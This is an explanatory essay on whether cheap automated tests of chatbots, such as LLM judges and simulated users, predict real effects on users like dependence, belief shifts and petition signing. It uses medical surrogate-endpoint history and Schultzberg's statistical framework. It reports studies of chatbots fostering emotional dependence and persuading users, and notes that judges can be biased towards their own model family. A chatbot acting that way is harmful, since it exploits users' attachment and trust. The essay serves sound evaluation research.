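# Validating Cheap Automated Tests of How AI Systems Affect Their Users

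## What a cheap test stands for and how human effects are measured

Talking to an AI chatbot can change someone's beliefs or mood, lead them to a decision, or leave them with a growing need to come back. Researchers detect these effects through user studies, in which they have people use an AI system and measure what changes. User studies are slow and expensive, so developers also rely on automated tests that examine only what the system writes and can be repeated for every new version. Validating such a test means checking whether its results correlate with the effects on people.

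Suppose a developer has made its chatbot warmer and wants to know whether the new version makes users more dependent on it. In a user study, two thousand paid volunteers might talk to the chatbot every weekday for a month, with a randomly chosen half using the new version and the rest using the old one. At the end, the researchers would compare how much people in each group expect to miss the chatbot and how many return to it once the payments stop. An automated test could take an afternoon. The developer would send both versions the same few hundred messages from imaginary lonely users, have a second language model mark every reply that encourages dependence, and compare the totals. This would measure a difference in the chatbot's replies, not in its effects on people.

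In 2025, OpenAI ran an automated test of this kind and reported it in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The addendum compared the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on October 3. OpenAI used a new set of test conversations, named Emotional Reliance, to check whether the model produced anything forbidden by its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. Language models did the grading. By the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made this test part of its safety review before release. The test measures only the model's output, not its users. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported OpenAI's figure of an 80 percent reduction, which referred to model behaviours that could enable overreliance. Dependence among users may have fallen by more, by less, or not at all.

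A *human outcome* is a measured change in a person's beliefs, decisions, feelings or dependence after using an AI system. A *proxy* is a cheaper measurement used in place of a human outcome. The same measurement can be either. For example, how much people enjoyed a conversation is an outcome if the developer cares about enjoyment itself, but a proxy if the developer uses it to predict how those people will be doing in a month.

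### Measuring effects on people

Beliefs are probably the easiest to measure. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 participants used a slider from 0 to 100 percent to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true or how far they agreed with an opinion. The slider could not be set to 50, so everybody had to take a side. Participants then read an AI response and gave a second rating. The researchers measured both belief switch, which is when a person crosses to the other side, and belief shift, which is how far a person moves towards or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 60 to 90 after an AI agrees with them has shifted by 30 points without switching, and a researcher who recorded only "true" or "false" would have found no effect. Highly confident AI responses shifted people's ratings but were less effective at making them switch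 sides.

Measuring effects on people's decisions requires a choice with something at stake. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk to UK adults about a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament or pig welfare, then gave them the chance to sign it. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. They could also direct real money to that organisation. Reliance, which means acting on an AI answer without checking it independently, is also a decision outcome. Researchers can measure it by counting how often people follow the advice.

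Researchers can measure feelings with questionnaires that earlier research has tested. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used several in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, including WHO-5, a short scale of general wellbeing. In their trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the chatbot by adjusting one model's internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking versions that displayed emotion and interest in the user. Participants filled in the questionnaires before and after the month, and the researchers also tracked mood just before and just after conversations. Warm versions left people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation but had no discernible effect on emotional health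 over the month.

Emotional dependence is a felt need for continued contact with the system, with distress or loss of control when the system is absent. A questionnaire can measure these feelings, and later behaviour gives some check on the answers. Every week, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate from 0 to 100 how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. After the last session, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot.

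A researcher can't tell from any of these instruments alone what caused a change. Reported sadness in the Kirk trial rose by almost 2 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, mostly because of the final week, when participants were about to lose access. If everyone had used a warm version, a researcher comparing the first week with the last would have attributed the whole rise to warmth. A control group prevents this mistake. The researchers assigned versions at random, so the groups differed on average only in the version they used. The gap between them (6 points more sadness with warm versions than with cold ones) is a *treatment effect*, the average difference in an outcome that one version causes compared with another. What the control group does also matters. In the petition experiments, the control group also talked to an AI model, but about neutral topics such as recycling,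 so the extra 19.7 percentage points of signatures in the second experiment reflect the persuasion and not just several minutes of chatting with an AI.

Even with a good control group, people's intentions, reports and actions can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants whether they wished to sign, then counted only those who completed every step on the website. Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by about 6 points, but the trial's last measurements came at the end of the four weeks, so it did not measure whether they later sought it. People can also report only what they notice. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of talking avatars and sustainable habits, cites research in which participants detected few of the manipulative turns in a conversation.

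In the Kirk trial, the 44 percent of participants who chose to say goodbye had reported far more sadness than the rest (65.6 against 35.9), so the questionnaire and the behaviour agree for individuals. They disagree when versions are compared, since warm versions raised reported sadness but made no detectable difference to goodbyes overall. This is because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people may have said goodbye just to be polite.

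Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar split between attitudes and actions. Across the fifteen combinations of model and conversation type in their first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 (1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none). Across the eight persuasion strategies in their second experiment, it was 0.18. Instructing the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best of these strategies at raising support but the worst at producing signatures. An exploratory analysis suggests that the split arose because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already did.

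Those two correlations are a weak test because they rest on only eight or fifteen points, all eight strategies raised signing by fairly similar amounts (16.2 to 23.7 percentage points), and sampling error in both effects pulls an observed correlation towards zero. However, the effects on attitudes correlated at 0.87 with how much participants said they had learned, so the attitude measure was capturing something real. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also reports that AI's advantage over professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm extended from attitudes to real donations. Attitude ratings may be sensitive enough to distinguish the effects of a chatbot from those of a human canvasser, but not the effects of one prompt from those of another. Comparing prompts is closer to what a developer needs.

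### Cheaper measurements

The most common proxy in the running example is a count. An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores or labels another model's output, reads the replies and marks a behaviour such as encouraging dependence. This makes it practical to test many models. Kirk and colleagues had 100 models answer 100 prompts each, and GPT-4.1 graded every answer from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking; the scores rose by 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025. Their month-long trial used about 400 people per version, so a user study of the same hundred models would need some 40,000 participants. However, while more steering towards warmth raised an automated grader's score, attachment among users in the trial peaked at moderate warmth and was lower for the warmest version. Past that peak, a higher score would go with lower attachment.

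A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the person in a conversation or answers in a participant's place. It lets a developer test long exchanges, including ones that would be unethical to stage with vulnerable people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes mental health benchmarks with "adversarial user simulations". *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a similar set-up for mental health conversations. Its 27 human annotators rated the simulated exchanges 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1 percent of 488 "clearly artificial". These ratings are good evidence that the transcripts read like real ones, but they don't show how a real person would be affected, because a simulated user has no mood or habits to measure a month later.

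Developers can also have experts read the transcripts. Experts' knowledge of what tends to harm patients or clients is valuable, but they are still judging text, and they don't always agree. Clinicians who rated model outputs for OpenAI agreed with each other between 71 and 77 percent of the time, The Star reported.

Ratings that users give straight after a conversation come closest to a human outcome, since real people supply them, and developers also train models on such ratings. They can mislead in two ways. First, approval changes with time. In the first session of the Kirk trial, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Second, users may not notice the behaviour being studied. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, notes that ratings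 of empathy, helpfulness or preference do not directly assess specific behaviours such as endorsement. For example, when OpenAI tested "safety summaries", part of its work on recognising risk that becomes clear only over time, users of everyday chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without them. That is a welcome result for a safety feature, but it also means that a developer could not tell from preference ratings in everyday chats whether the feature was there.

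### Four claims about a proxy

A developer who calls a test "validated" may mean any of several things. Schultzberg (2026) distinguishes four claims in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, and the chatbot that has become warmer can illustrate all of them.

*Output-level validity* is agreement between automated labels and human labels on single outputs or conversations, such as whether a human reader would also mark a reply that the judge marked as encouraging dependence. This is the easiest claim for developers to check because it needs only some transcripts and a few annotators. In the clinical auditing framework, the judge's safety ratings correlated at 0.49 with those of an individual human, and two humans rating the same item correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore did as well as another person would have, although people did not agree very closely. A judge can also rank items much as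 humans do but give them different scores. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) measured how far models endorse premature decisions. Two coders and an LLM judge ranked 72 items similarly (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the coders' scores were about 24 points higher. A developer could use that judge to compare two versions, but the gap in scores would be a problem for a rule such as "release if the score is below 50".

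*Cross-system validity* is agreement between a proxy and human assessments on how different models rank. For example, if an LLM judge ranks a developer's chatbot third among six competing chatbots for encouraging dependence, people should rank it third too. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026) compared how four human annotators and several LLM judges ranked six models for emotional companionship. The rankings correlated at 0.545, and the main discrepancy was one DeepSeek model that the judges ranked higher than the annotators did. With six models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Competing models also differ from each other in many ways, so a proxy that can tell them apart may still fail to distinguish this month's version of a chatbot from last month's.

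*Unit-level surrogacy* holds within a trial if the treatment affects each person's outcome only through that person's proxy value. Participants whose chatbots gave them the same number of dependence-encouraging replies should then end the month equally dependent on average, whether they used the old version or the new one. The claim fails if the new version also remembers birthdays and this makes people attached without adding to the count. Schultzberg points out that an ordinary automated test cannot check the claim, because the judge scores replies to test prompts while the outcome is measured in users, so no single person has both values. To check it, a researcher would have to score each participant's own conversations.

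*Trial-level surrogacy* holds if, across many changes to a system, effects on the proxy predict effects on the human outcome. Suppose the developer has revised its chatbot thirty times and run a user study each time, measuring the change in the judge's count and the change in dependence. If the first predicts the second across those revisions, the developer can run only the automated test on revision thirty-one and estimate fairly well what a user study would find, provided that this revision is the same sort of change as the others. Replacing a user study requires this claim, which is the expensive one to support because someone has to run the thirty studies first.

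Strong evidence for one of the four does not necessarily count as partial evidence for the next. Schultzberg proves that unit-level surrogacy can hold completely while trial-level surrogacy fails, and the reverse. As an invented example of the first case, suppose that every flagged reply deepens dependence in a trial with lonely users, but irritates people and drives them away in a trial with busy office workers. Within each trial the new version works only through the flagged replies, so unit-level surrogacy holds in both, but a developer who knows only that the count of flagged replies went up cannot tell whether dependence rose or fell. For the reverse case, suppose that training for warmth always raises the count and dependence in step, while the flagged replies themselves do nothing. The count then predicts dependence perfectly, so trial-level surrogacy holds, but unit-level surrogacy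 fails because the dependence does not arise through the flagged replies. Output-level agreement is even further removed from effects on users, because a judge and a panel of clinicians can agree on every label even if the labelled behaviour affects nobody.

### Single replies and whole interactions

Many automated tests are also limited because they score only one reply to one prompt, and a better judge would not fix this. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* that the harms at issue here mostly arise through repeated exchange. Small effects can add up, as when slightly biased answers shape a manager's hiring decisions over many consultations. Empathetic replies that are each harmless can together lead to attachment. Some model behaviours, such as expressing human-like desires, sometimes appear only after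 several turns, so a test that stops at the first reply misses them. The paper's example is a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months, and whose decisions and attachments gradually change even though every reply passes the safety tests.

Developers have run into the same difficulty. OpenAI lists long conversations among the places where its safeguards can fall short.

Ibrahim and colleagues call for tests of the interaction between user and model. They class a test as static if it only has human raters score single replies. An automated test with realistic simulated users can count as interactive if it captures how the exchange develops over several turns and if researchers have confirmed its effects on real users. They also object that standard test prompts are written as if all users were the same, when people differ in expertise, background and state of mind, and models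 adapt to those differences.

Even a whole conversation may be too short to reveal some effects on users. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 other participants had one session with the chatbot. The chatbot's warmth did not affect who said goodbye, or people's beliefs a month later about whether AI is conscious. After four weeks of daily use, both depended on how warm the chatbot was. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbot versions within each trial but did not randomize people between the two trials, so the contrast is only suggestive. A simulated conversation of twenty turns would correspond to the single session.

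None of this rules out cheap tests of single replies. Ibrahim and colleagues expect that once an experiment with people has linked a pattern of model behaviour to an effect, developers can look for that pattern in static tests. This saves money if the link still holds after the next change to the model, which is the trial-level claim again.

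## Surrogate endpoints and the Upworthy headline experiments

Long before chatbots existed, medical researchers were asking when one measurement can replace another. In a drug trial, a *surrogate endpoint* is an early or cheap measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a cancer researcher may record whether tumours shrink, because it could take ten years to find out how long the patients live. Some surrogates have worked well, but others have misled doctors about drugs that were killing people. Statisticians developed methods for telling reliable surrogates from misleading ones, and Schultzberg's analysis of AI tests uses those methods.

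### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths. To find out, investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 2,309 patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used heart monitors to see whether the extra beats subsided. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 patients. For the main comparison, the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

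Every patient in the comparison had therefore shown an improvement in the surrogate on treatment. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The final count, which Journal Watch (1991) summarised, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

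The mistake was to assume that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths, and a more accurate heart monitor would not have prevented it. Similarly, checking that an LLM judge agrees with human readers about a system's outputs does not test whether their ratings predict the system's effects on users.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice required the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. Once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate values, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the prediction of the outcome. This criterion is unit-level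 surrogacy. If the extra heartbeats had met it, two patients with identical heart recordings would have had the same risk of dying, even if one took the drug and the other took the placebo.

Researchers have found the criterion hard to use. Molenberghs (2002) notes that it is not straightforward to verify, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, describes it as important in concept but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers must show that no treatment effect remains after they account for the surrogate, and a small trial will often fail to detect an effect that does remain. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, which examines artery thickness in trials of cholesterol drugs, also points out that a marker can meet Prentice's conditions for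 one intervention and fail them for another.

An association between surrogate and outcome is much easier to find, but it is not enough to tell whether a treatment helps or harms. In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves the surrogate, improving the surrogate is good for the outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Hua Chen, Zhi Geng and Jinzhu Jia named the paradox in 2007, in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions then in use. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the arrhythmia drugs as a notable example.

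Suppose that each dependence-encouraging reply from a chatbot adds 0.2 points to a user's dependence score over a month, and that a new version sends ten fewer of them, which by itself would lower the score by 2 points. But the new version also remembers personal details from earlier conversations, which adds 5 points, so the score rises by 3. The developer would be right that the flagged replies do harm and that the new version sends fewer of them, but would still have released a version that makes people more dependent.

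### Comparing effects across many trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians compared many trials instead of asking whether the surrogate captures everything within one. For each trial, they estimated the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. On a graph, each trial is one dot. If the dots lie close to a line, a researcher with a new trial can measure the effect on the surrogate and use the line to roughly predict the effect on the outcome. This works even if nobody knows why the two effects move together.

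Statisticians usually summarise the fit with the squared correlation, or R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the surrogate effects account for. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates from breast cancer. The first is whether drug treatment has eliminated the tumour by the time of surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose tumours had gone suffered relapses and other serious events at less than half the rate of the rest (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the same trials, the R² between treatments' effects on tumour elimination and their effects on later events was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.25. Tumour elimination is therefore useful for predicting which patients are likely to do well, but not for telling which drug is better.

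The other surrogate is the time that patients with one type of breast cancer live without the disease returning. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, treatments' effects on this time predicted their effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. About a fifth of these patients relapse or die within six years, but it takes about thirteen years for a fifth to die, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

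Buyse and colleagues explain how a surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes but fail to predict treatment effects across trials. A treatment may affect survival directly, such as through a toxic side effect. Other factors may also influence both measurements. For example, low-risk patients tend to do well on the surrogate and on survival whatever drug they take. Tests of chatbots probably have the same problem. Lonely people may prompt more replies that encourage dependence and may also be more likely to become dependent. The number of such replies would then predict dependence even if the replies didn't cause it.

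Arguably the most important explanation, in their view, is that doctors act on the surrogate. If patients whose tumours remain then get more aggressive treatment, survival may be the same with a drug that eliminates fewer tumours as with one that eliminates more. A chatbot developer would weaken the link between the surrogate and the outcome in the same way by showing break reminders to users whose conversations contained many flagged replies.

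Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, ask when a model's prediction of a patient's outcome can replace the outcome itself. A model might accurately predict heart failure from heart recordings of untreated patients, but its prediction is a good surrogate only if the recordings also reflect how the treatment changes the risk. Researchers cannot test that without outcomes from treated patients. They can be more confident when the model only automates a measurement that is already the endpoint, such as a pathologist's reading of a tissue sample. An LLM judge that reproduces clinicians' ratings would justify the same confidence only if the developer ultimately cared about those ratings rather than users' dependence.

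### One change to an AI system as one trial

Schultzberg, a researcher at Spotify, gives each change to an AI system, such as a revised prompt or a new model, the role of one clinical trial. His proof that trial-level and unit-level surrogacy are logically independent uses two small constructions. In the first, each user's outcome depends on the version only through that user's score, so unit-level surrogacy holds for every change. The size and direction of the dependence differ from one change to the next:

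| Change | Effect on score | Outcome gained per point of score | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

If a developer sees the score rise by 2 points, the change could be C or D, and the outcome is as likely to have fallen as risen. A 1-point rise is no more informative. A change's effect on the score gives no information about its effect on the outcome, even though the score fully explains the outcome within each change.

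In the other construction, every change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but the chance differences between users in score and in outcome are unrelated. For example, if a change raises both averages from 0 to 2, users with a score of 1 have an average outcome of 0 on the old version and 2 on the new one. Knowing the version helps predict the outcome even when the score is known, so unit-level surrogacy fails. Yet the developer could still learn every change's effect on the average outcome from its effect on the average score.

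### How noise hides a link

Developers can't observe true effects, so they estimate the score effect from a limited number of test prompts and the outcome effect from a limited number of users. Sampling error in either estimate scatters the dots. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer-support chatbot. The score is the share of replies that a judge accepts as correctly resolving the customer's problem. The outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days. Both effects are in percentage points.

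The squared correlation between the true effects is

R² = covariance² ÷ (variance of score effects × variance of outcome effects)

and in the example it is 0.6. To find what the developer would see instead, each measurement needs a reliability, which is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between changes. The true score effects have a variance of 4 and sampling error adds 1, so the score's reliability is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The true outcome effects have a variance of only 0.09, and a typical experiment has a standard error of 0.3 points, which adds another 0.3² = 0.09, so the outcome's reliability is 0.5. The squared correlation in the records then tends towards

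0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who took 0.24 at face value might abandon a useful test. The same shrinkage makes the low correlations between attitudes and petition signatures in the Hackenburg experiments hard to interpret.

Experimenters normally report their standard errors, so Schultzberg can subtract the known noise from the observed variances. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much noise as real variation in both measurements, uncorrected estimates of R² were too low by 0.37 on average. The correction removed most of this bias, leaving estimates too high by only 0.03 on average, but individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

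The correction relies on the errors in the two measurements being unrelated. This is plausible when the score comes from fixed test prompts and the outcome from live users. But if a researcher scores the same conversations in which the outcomes arise, an unusually chatty group of participants could push both estimates up together. In Schultzberg's simulation, where the true value was 0.6, the corrected estimate rose to 0.86 when the errors had a correlation of 0.3 and to 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. This is a problem for chatbot studies because researchers would score participants' own conversations to check unit-level surrogacy, and the same data can make the trial-level link look almost perfect when it isn't.

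### From a score gain to a decision

Suppose now that the developer knows the true relationship and has tested a new change on prompts alone. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, which makes the expected outcome a straight-line function of the score gain, with equal scatter around the line at every point. The expected outcome effect is then

mean outcome effect + slope × (observed gain − mean score effect)

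where the slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the score effects plus the error variance of the new test. In the example the mean score effect is 0.5 and the mean outcome effect is 0.05. The covariance is the square root of 0.6 × 4 × 0.09, or about 0.465, and dividing by 4 + 1 gives a slope of 0.093. For an observed gain of 3 points, the expected outcome effect is

0.05 + 0.093 × (3 − 0.5) = 0.28 points.

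The error variance in the denominator flattens the slope. Some large observed gains are due to chance, so the formula moves the prediction towards the average change.

The developer also needs to know how far the true effect might lie from 0.28. The remaining variance is 0.09 − 0.465² ÷ 5 = 0.047, which is a standard deviation of 0.216. Zero is therefore 1.3 standard deviations below the expected effect, and a normal distribution has 9.6 percent of its mass below that point. Even after a gain six times the average, there is roughly a one in ten chance that the change does nothing for customers or harms them. The risk at other gains follows in the same way:

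| Observed score gain (points) | Expected outcome effect (points) | Chance that the true effect is zero or negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 10% |
| 3.8 | 0.36 | 5% |

Schultzberg uses these risks to derive a rule with three possible decisions. With a 10 percent limit on risk, the developer ships any change that gains at least 2.94 points. The developer drops any change that loses at least 3.02 points, because the chance that it would have helped is below 10 percent. The developer tests any change in between in an experiment on users. If the outcome is undesirable, such as dependence, the developer can apply the same rule to reductions.

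The rule saves fewer user studies than you might expect from an R² of 0.6. The developer ships about 14 percent of changes and rejects about 6 percent without one, so four in five still need a study. With an R² of 0.3, about 97 percent need one, and even with an R² of 0.9 more than half do. Halving the automated test's standard error helps somewhat, lowering the shipping threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

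The rule is also not enough for a developer worried about serious harm. It limits the probability that a change is bad on average, but it counts a change that slightly lowers satisfaction as the same mistake as one that makes many people dependent. It also ignores harm to a small group of users if the average improves.

### Judges that treat two versions differently

More test prompts reduce sampling error, but they do not correct an LLM judge's bias towards one version. Errors matter little if the judge makes them at the same rate on both versions. In Schultzberg's example, the judge accepts 90 percent of good replies and rejects 95 percent of bad ones, which shrinks every score difference by 15 percent but does not change which version scores higher.

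Suppose instead that the new version's style slightly lowers the judge's acceptance rate for its good replies, to 87 percent. Out of 1,000 replies, the old version produces 630 good ones and the new version 650, an improvement of 2 percentage points. The judge accepts 567 of the old version's good replies and an average of 18.5 bad ones, for a total of 585.5. For the new version, it accepts an average of 565.5 good replies and 17.5 bad ones, for a total of 583. The better version gets the lower score, and testing on more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

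A three-point difference in accuracy is easy to miss in an ordinary check of a judge against human labels, especially if the check combines replies from both versions. If the developer knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by up to three points between versions, then given the observed score, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points. Schultzberg recommends having humans label replies from each version separately. He also mentions that language models tend to favour their own writing, which is a documented cause of such differences. A developer that switches to a new model from the same family as its judge should therefore expect this problem.

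The judge scored endorsement of premature decisions lower than the human coders did, so we can use it to compare two versions only if that gap is the same for both.

### The Upworthy headline experiments

Schultzberg then applied the method to real experiments from Upworthy, an American media site that used to show visitors different headlines for the same article and record which attracted more clicks. The Upworthy Research Archive holds 32,487 of these randomised experiments. He used the 4,873 set aside for exploratory analysis, dropped 1,050 tests from a period when the randomisation had failed, and required a minimum number of views. He also kept only one comparison per article so that no data counted twice. This left 183 headline changes.

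The proxy was a rating by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It scored each headline five times from 0 to 100 for how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, rather than withholding the point to get a click. The outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise. The reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise should have reduced the observed R² by only about a third. Even after correcting for noise, changes in clarity explained only about 2 percent of the variation in changes in clicks (R² = 0.023). Because the link was so weak, the fitted rule required a clarity gain of 134 points before shipping a headline. The largest possible gain was 100 points, and all 183 changes went to an experiment.

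The result is only limited evidence against LLM judges, because Schultzberg deliberately chose a proxy that measured something different from the outcome. A headline can attract clicks by being unclear. He acknowledges that a judge asked to predict clicks might have done much better. The analysis does show that a proxy and an outcome can both be measured well without being linked, and that the rule defaults to experiments when there is no link.

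This result does not show that the rule works when a link exists. He had set aside half of the click data to check the rule's decisions against fresh outcomes, but he never used it because no changes passed the rule. The evidence that shipped changes would turn out well comes from simulations, and most of those draw their data from the distribution that the rule assumes. When he drew one change in five from a second group with a weaker link, the estimated R² was about right, but 26 percent of the shipped changes were failures, although the rule was supposed to keep that figure to 10 percent at most.

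Headlines are also very different from chatbots. A visitor reads one line and clicks or moves on, so the researchers know the result at once. A chatbot user helps write the conversation, and the dependence or belief change being studied may take weeks to develop. Clicks are automatic records of what people did, while many of the chatbot outcomes are questionnaire answers. The archive does contain a large number of randomised changes with the same outcome measured each time, which chatbot researchers mostly lack. That makes it useful for testing the statistics, but the value of 0.023 is not evidence about whether a count of flagged replies predicts dependence.

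### Whether the next change resembles the last ones

Schultzberg's strongest assumption, by his own description, is that past changes and the new one come from the same population of changes, with the same relationship between score and outcome. An example from medicine suggests that this may not hold. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. Buyse and colleagues report that the R² was 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials. The surrogate was the same, but patients in the early trials had few treatments available after their disease progressed, while later patients had more, so what happened after progression came to matter for survival. Buyse and colleagues also warn that a link that held for older drugs may not hold for a drug with a new mechanism.

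A developer's record of past changes will usually mix several kinds, such as small prompt edits and complete model replacements. Pooling them can create a correlation between score effects and outcome effects that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose that the two effects are unrelated within each of two equal-sized groups of changes, and each has a variance of 1 there, but both average −3 in one group and +3 in the other. The R² is 0 within each group but 0.81 when the groups are pooled, because the score effect indicates which group a change came from. Schultzberg regards comparisons between competing models as the extreme case, since their capabilities differ far more than those of two successive versions of one product.

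His remedy is to define the kinds of change before looking at the data and to estimate the link separately for each kind. This is sound advice, but it leaves less data for each estimate. The 183 headline changes fell into ten classes by features of the text, with 9 to 27 in each. The highest estimated R² was 0.15, and he could not rule out a link of zero in any class.

The shape of the relationship between score and outcome may also change. In a linear relationship, each extra point of score changes the outcome by the same amount, but in the Kirk trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth.

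Once a developer relies on a test, the link between its scores and user outcomes can also weaken without the developer noticing. Changes released on the basis of scores alone produce no outcome data unless the developer still runs experiments on a random share of them.

### How many changes a validation needs

A study that compares two versions of a chatbot yields one difference in the score and one difference in the outcome, which together make a single dot on the graph. A line of any slope can pass through one dot, so the developer can't tell how much the outcome tends to change with the score. Judging how reliable the relationship is would require several dots, to see how widely they scatter around a line.

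Adding a third version gives two dots if the researcher compares both new versions with the same old one. A straight line fits two dots exactly, so the correlation will be 1 or −1 whatever the true relationship is. The two dots also share a control group, so they aren't independent evidence. If the people in that group happened to be unusually contented, both new versions would look worse.

Testing many versions that differ in a single trait, like the five in the Kirk trial, only partly solves the problem. It is a good way to find out what more warmth does, but it provides little evidence about whether the same score would predict the effect of adding a memory or changing the underlying model.

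Medical researchers have drawn conclusions from between 8 and 22 trials, with wide margins of error. With ten changes and an observed correlation of 0.77 (an R² of about 0.6), the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.27 to 0.94, which puts the R² between 0.07 and 0.89. The proxy might be nearly useless or good enough to replace a large share of user studies.

Schultzberg simulated records of 100, 200 and 400 past changes, with a true R² of 0.6 and a 5 percent limit on the share of shipped changes that fail. The average failure rate under the rule stayed below the limit at all three sizes. But a developer has only one record, and one in five of the 100-change records produced a rule that exceeded the limit. That share fell to 13 percent with 200 changes and 6 percent with 400. In the worst single case, 17 percent of shipped changes failed.

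A company that runs experiments on its website every day can reach these numbers when it measures clicks or resolved support requests, but they are far harder to reach for emotional dependence. Testing 100 changes in separate two-version trials, with groups as large as those in the Kirk study, would take about 80,000 participants. Smaller trials would cost less, but they would make the outcome less reliable and so require more changes. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) proposes a statistical method that combines model predictions with a limited number of measured outcomes. Such methods could make each trial cheaper, but they would not reduce the number of different changes needed.

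It takes much less data to show that a proxy is unreliable than to validate it. A single large arrhythmia trial was enough to show that suppressing extra heartbeats could go along with more deaths. A trial comparing two versions of a chatbot can likewise show that a test is unreliable if users of the higher-scoring version clearly do worse.

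## Two behaviour benchmarks, one checked with users and one with experts

A chatbot that claims to have feelings or childhood memories may lead users to see it as a kind of person. Researchers worry that these users will trust the chatbot too readily, confide in it or grow attached to it. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) presents AnthroBench, an automated test for human-like behaviour, and a user study run to check it.

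### Counting human-like behaviours

AnthroBench covers 14 behaviours in four categories:

| Category | Behaviours |
|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns |
| Claims to have inner states | Desires, emotions, agency |
| Claims to have a body | A physical form, movement, sensory experience |
| Relationship-building | Empathy, validation of the user's feelings and opinions, relatability, explicit references to a friendship or romance with the user |

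The researchers wrote 120 opening questions, such as what the chatbot most liked doing as a child. They used a language model to adapt each question to eight situations, including planning a trip and recovering from burnout, which gave 960 opening messages. A simulated user, played by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, sent each message and continued the conversation for five turns. Each tested model therefore produced 4,800 replies. A simple search counted the pronouns. For the other 13 behaviours, LLM judges from three different companies labelled every reply, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two judges found it.

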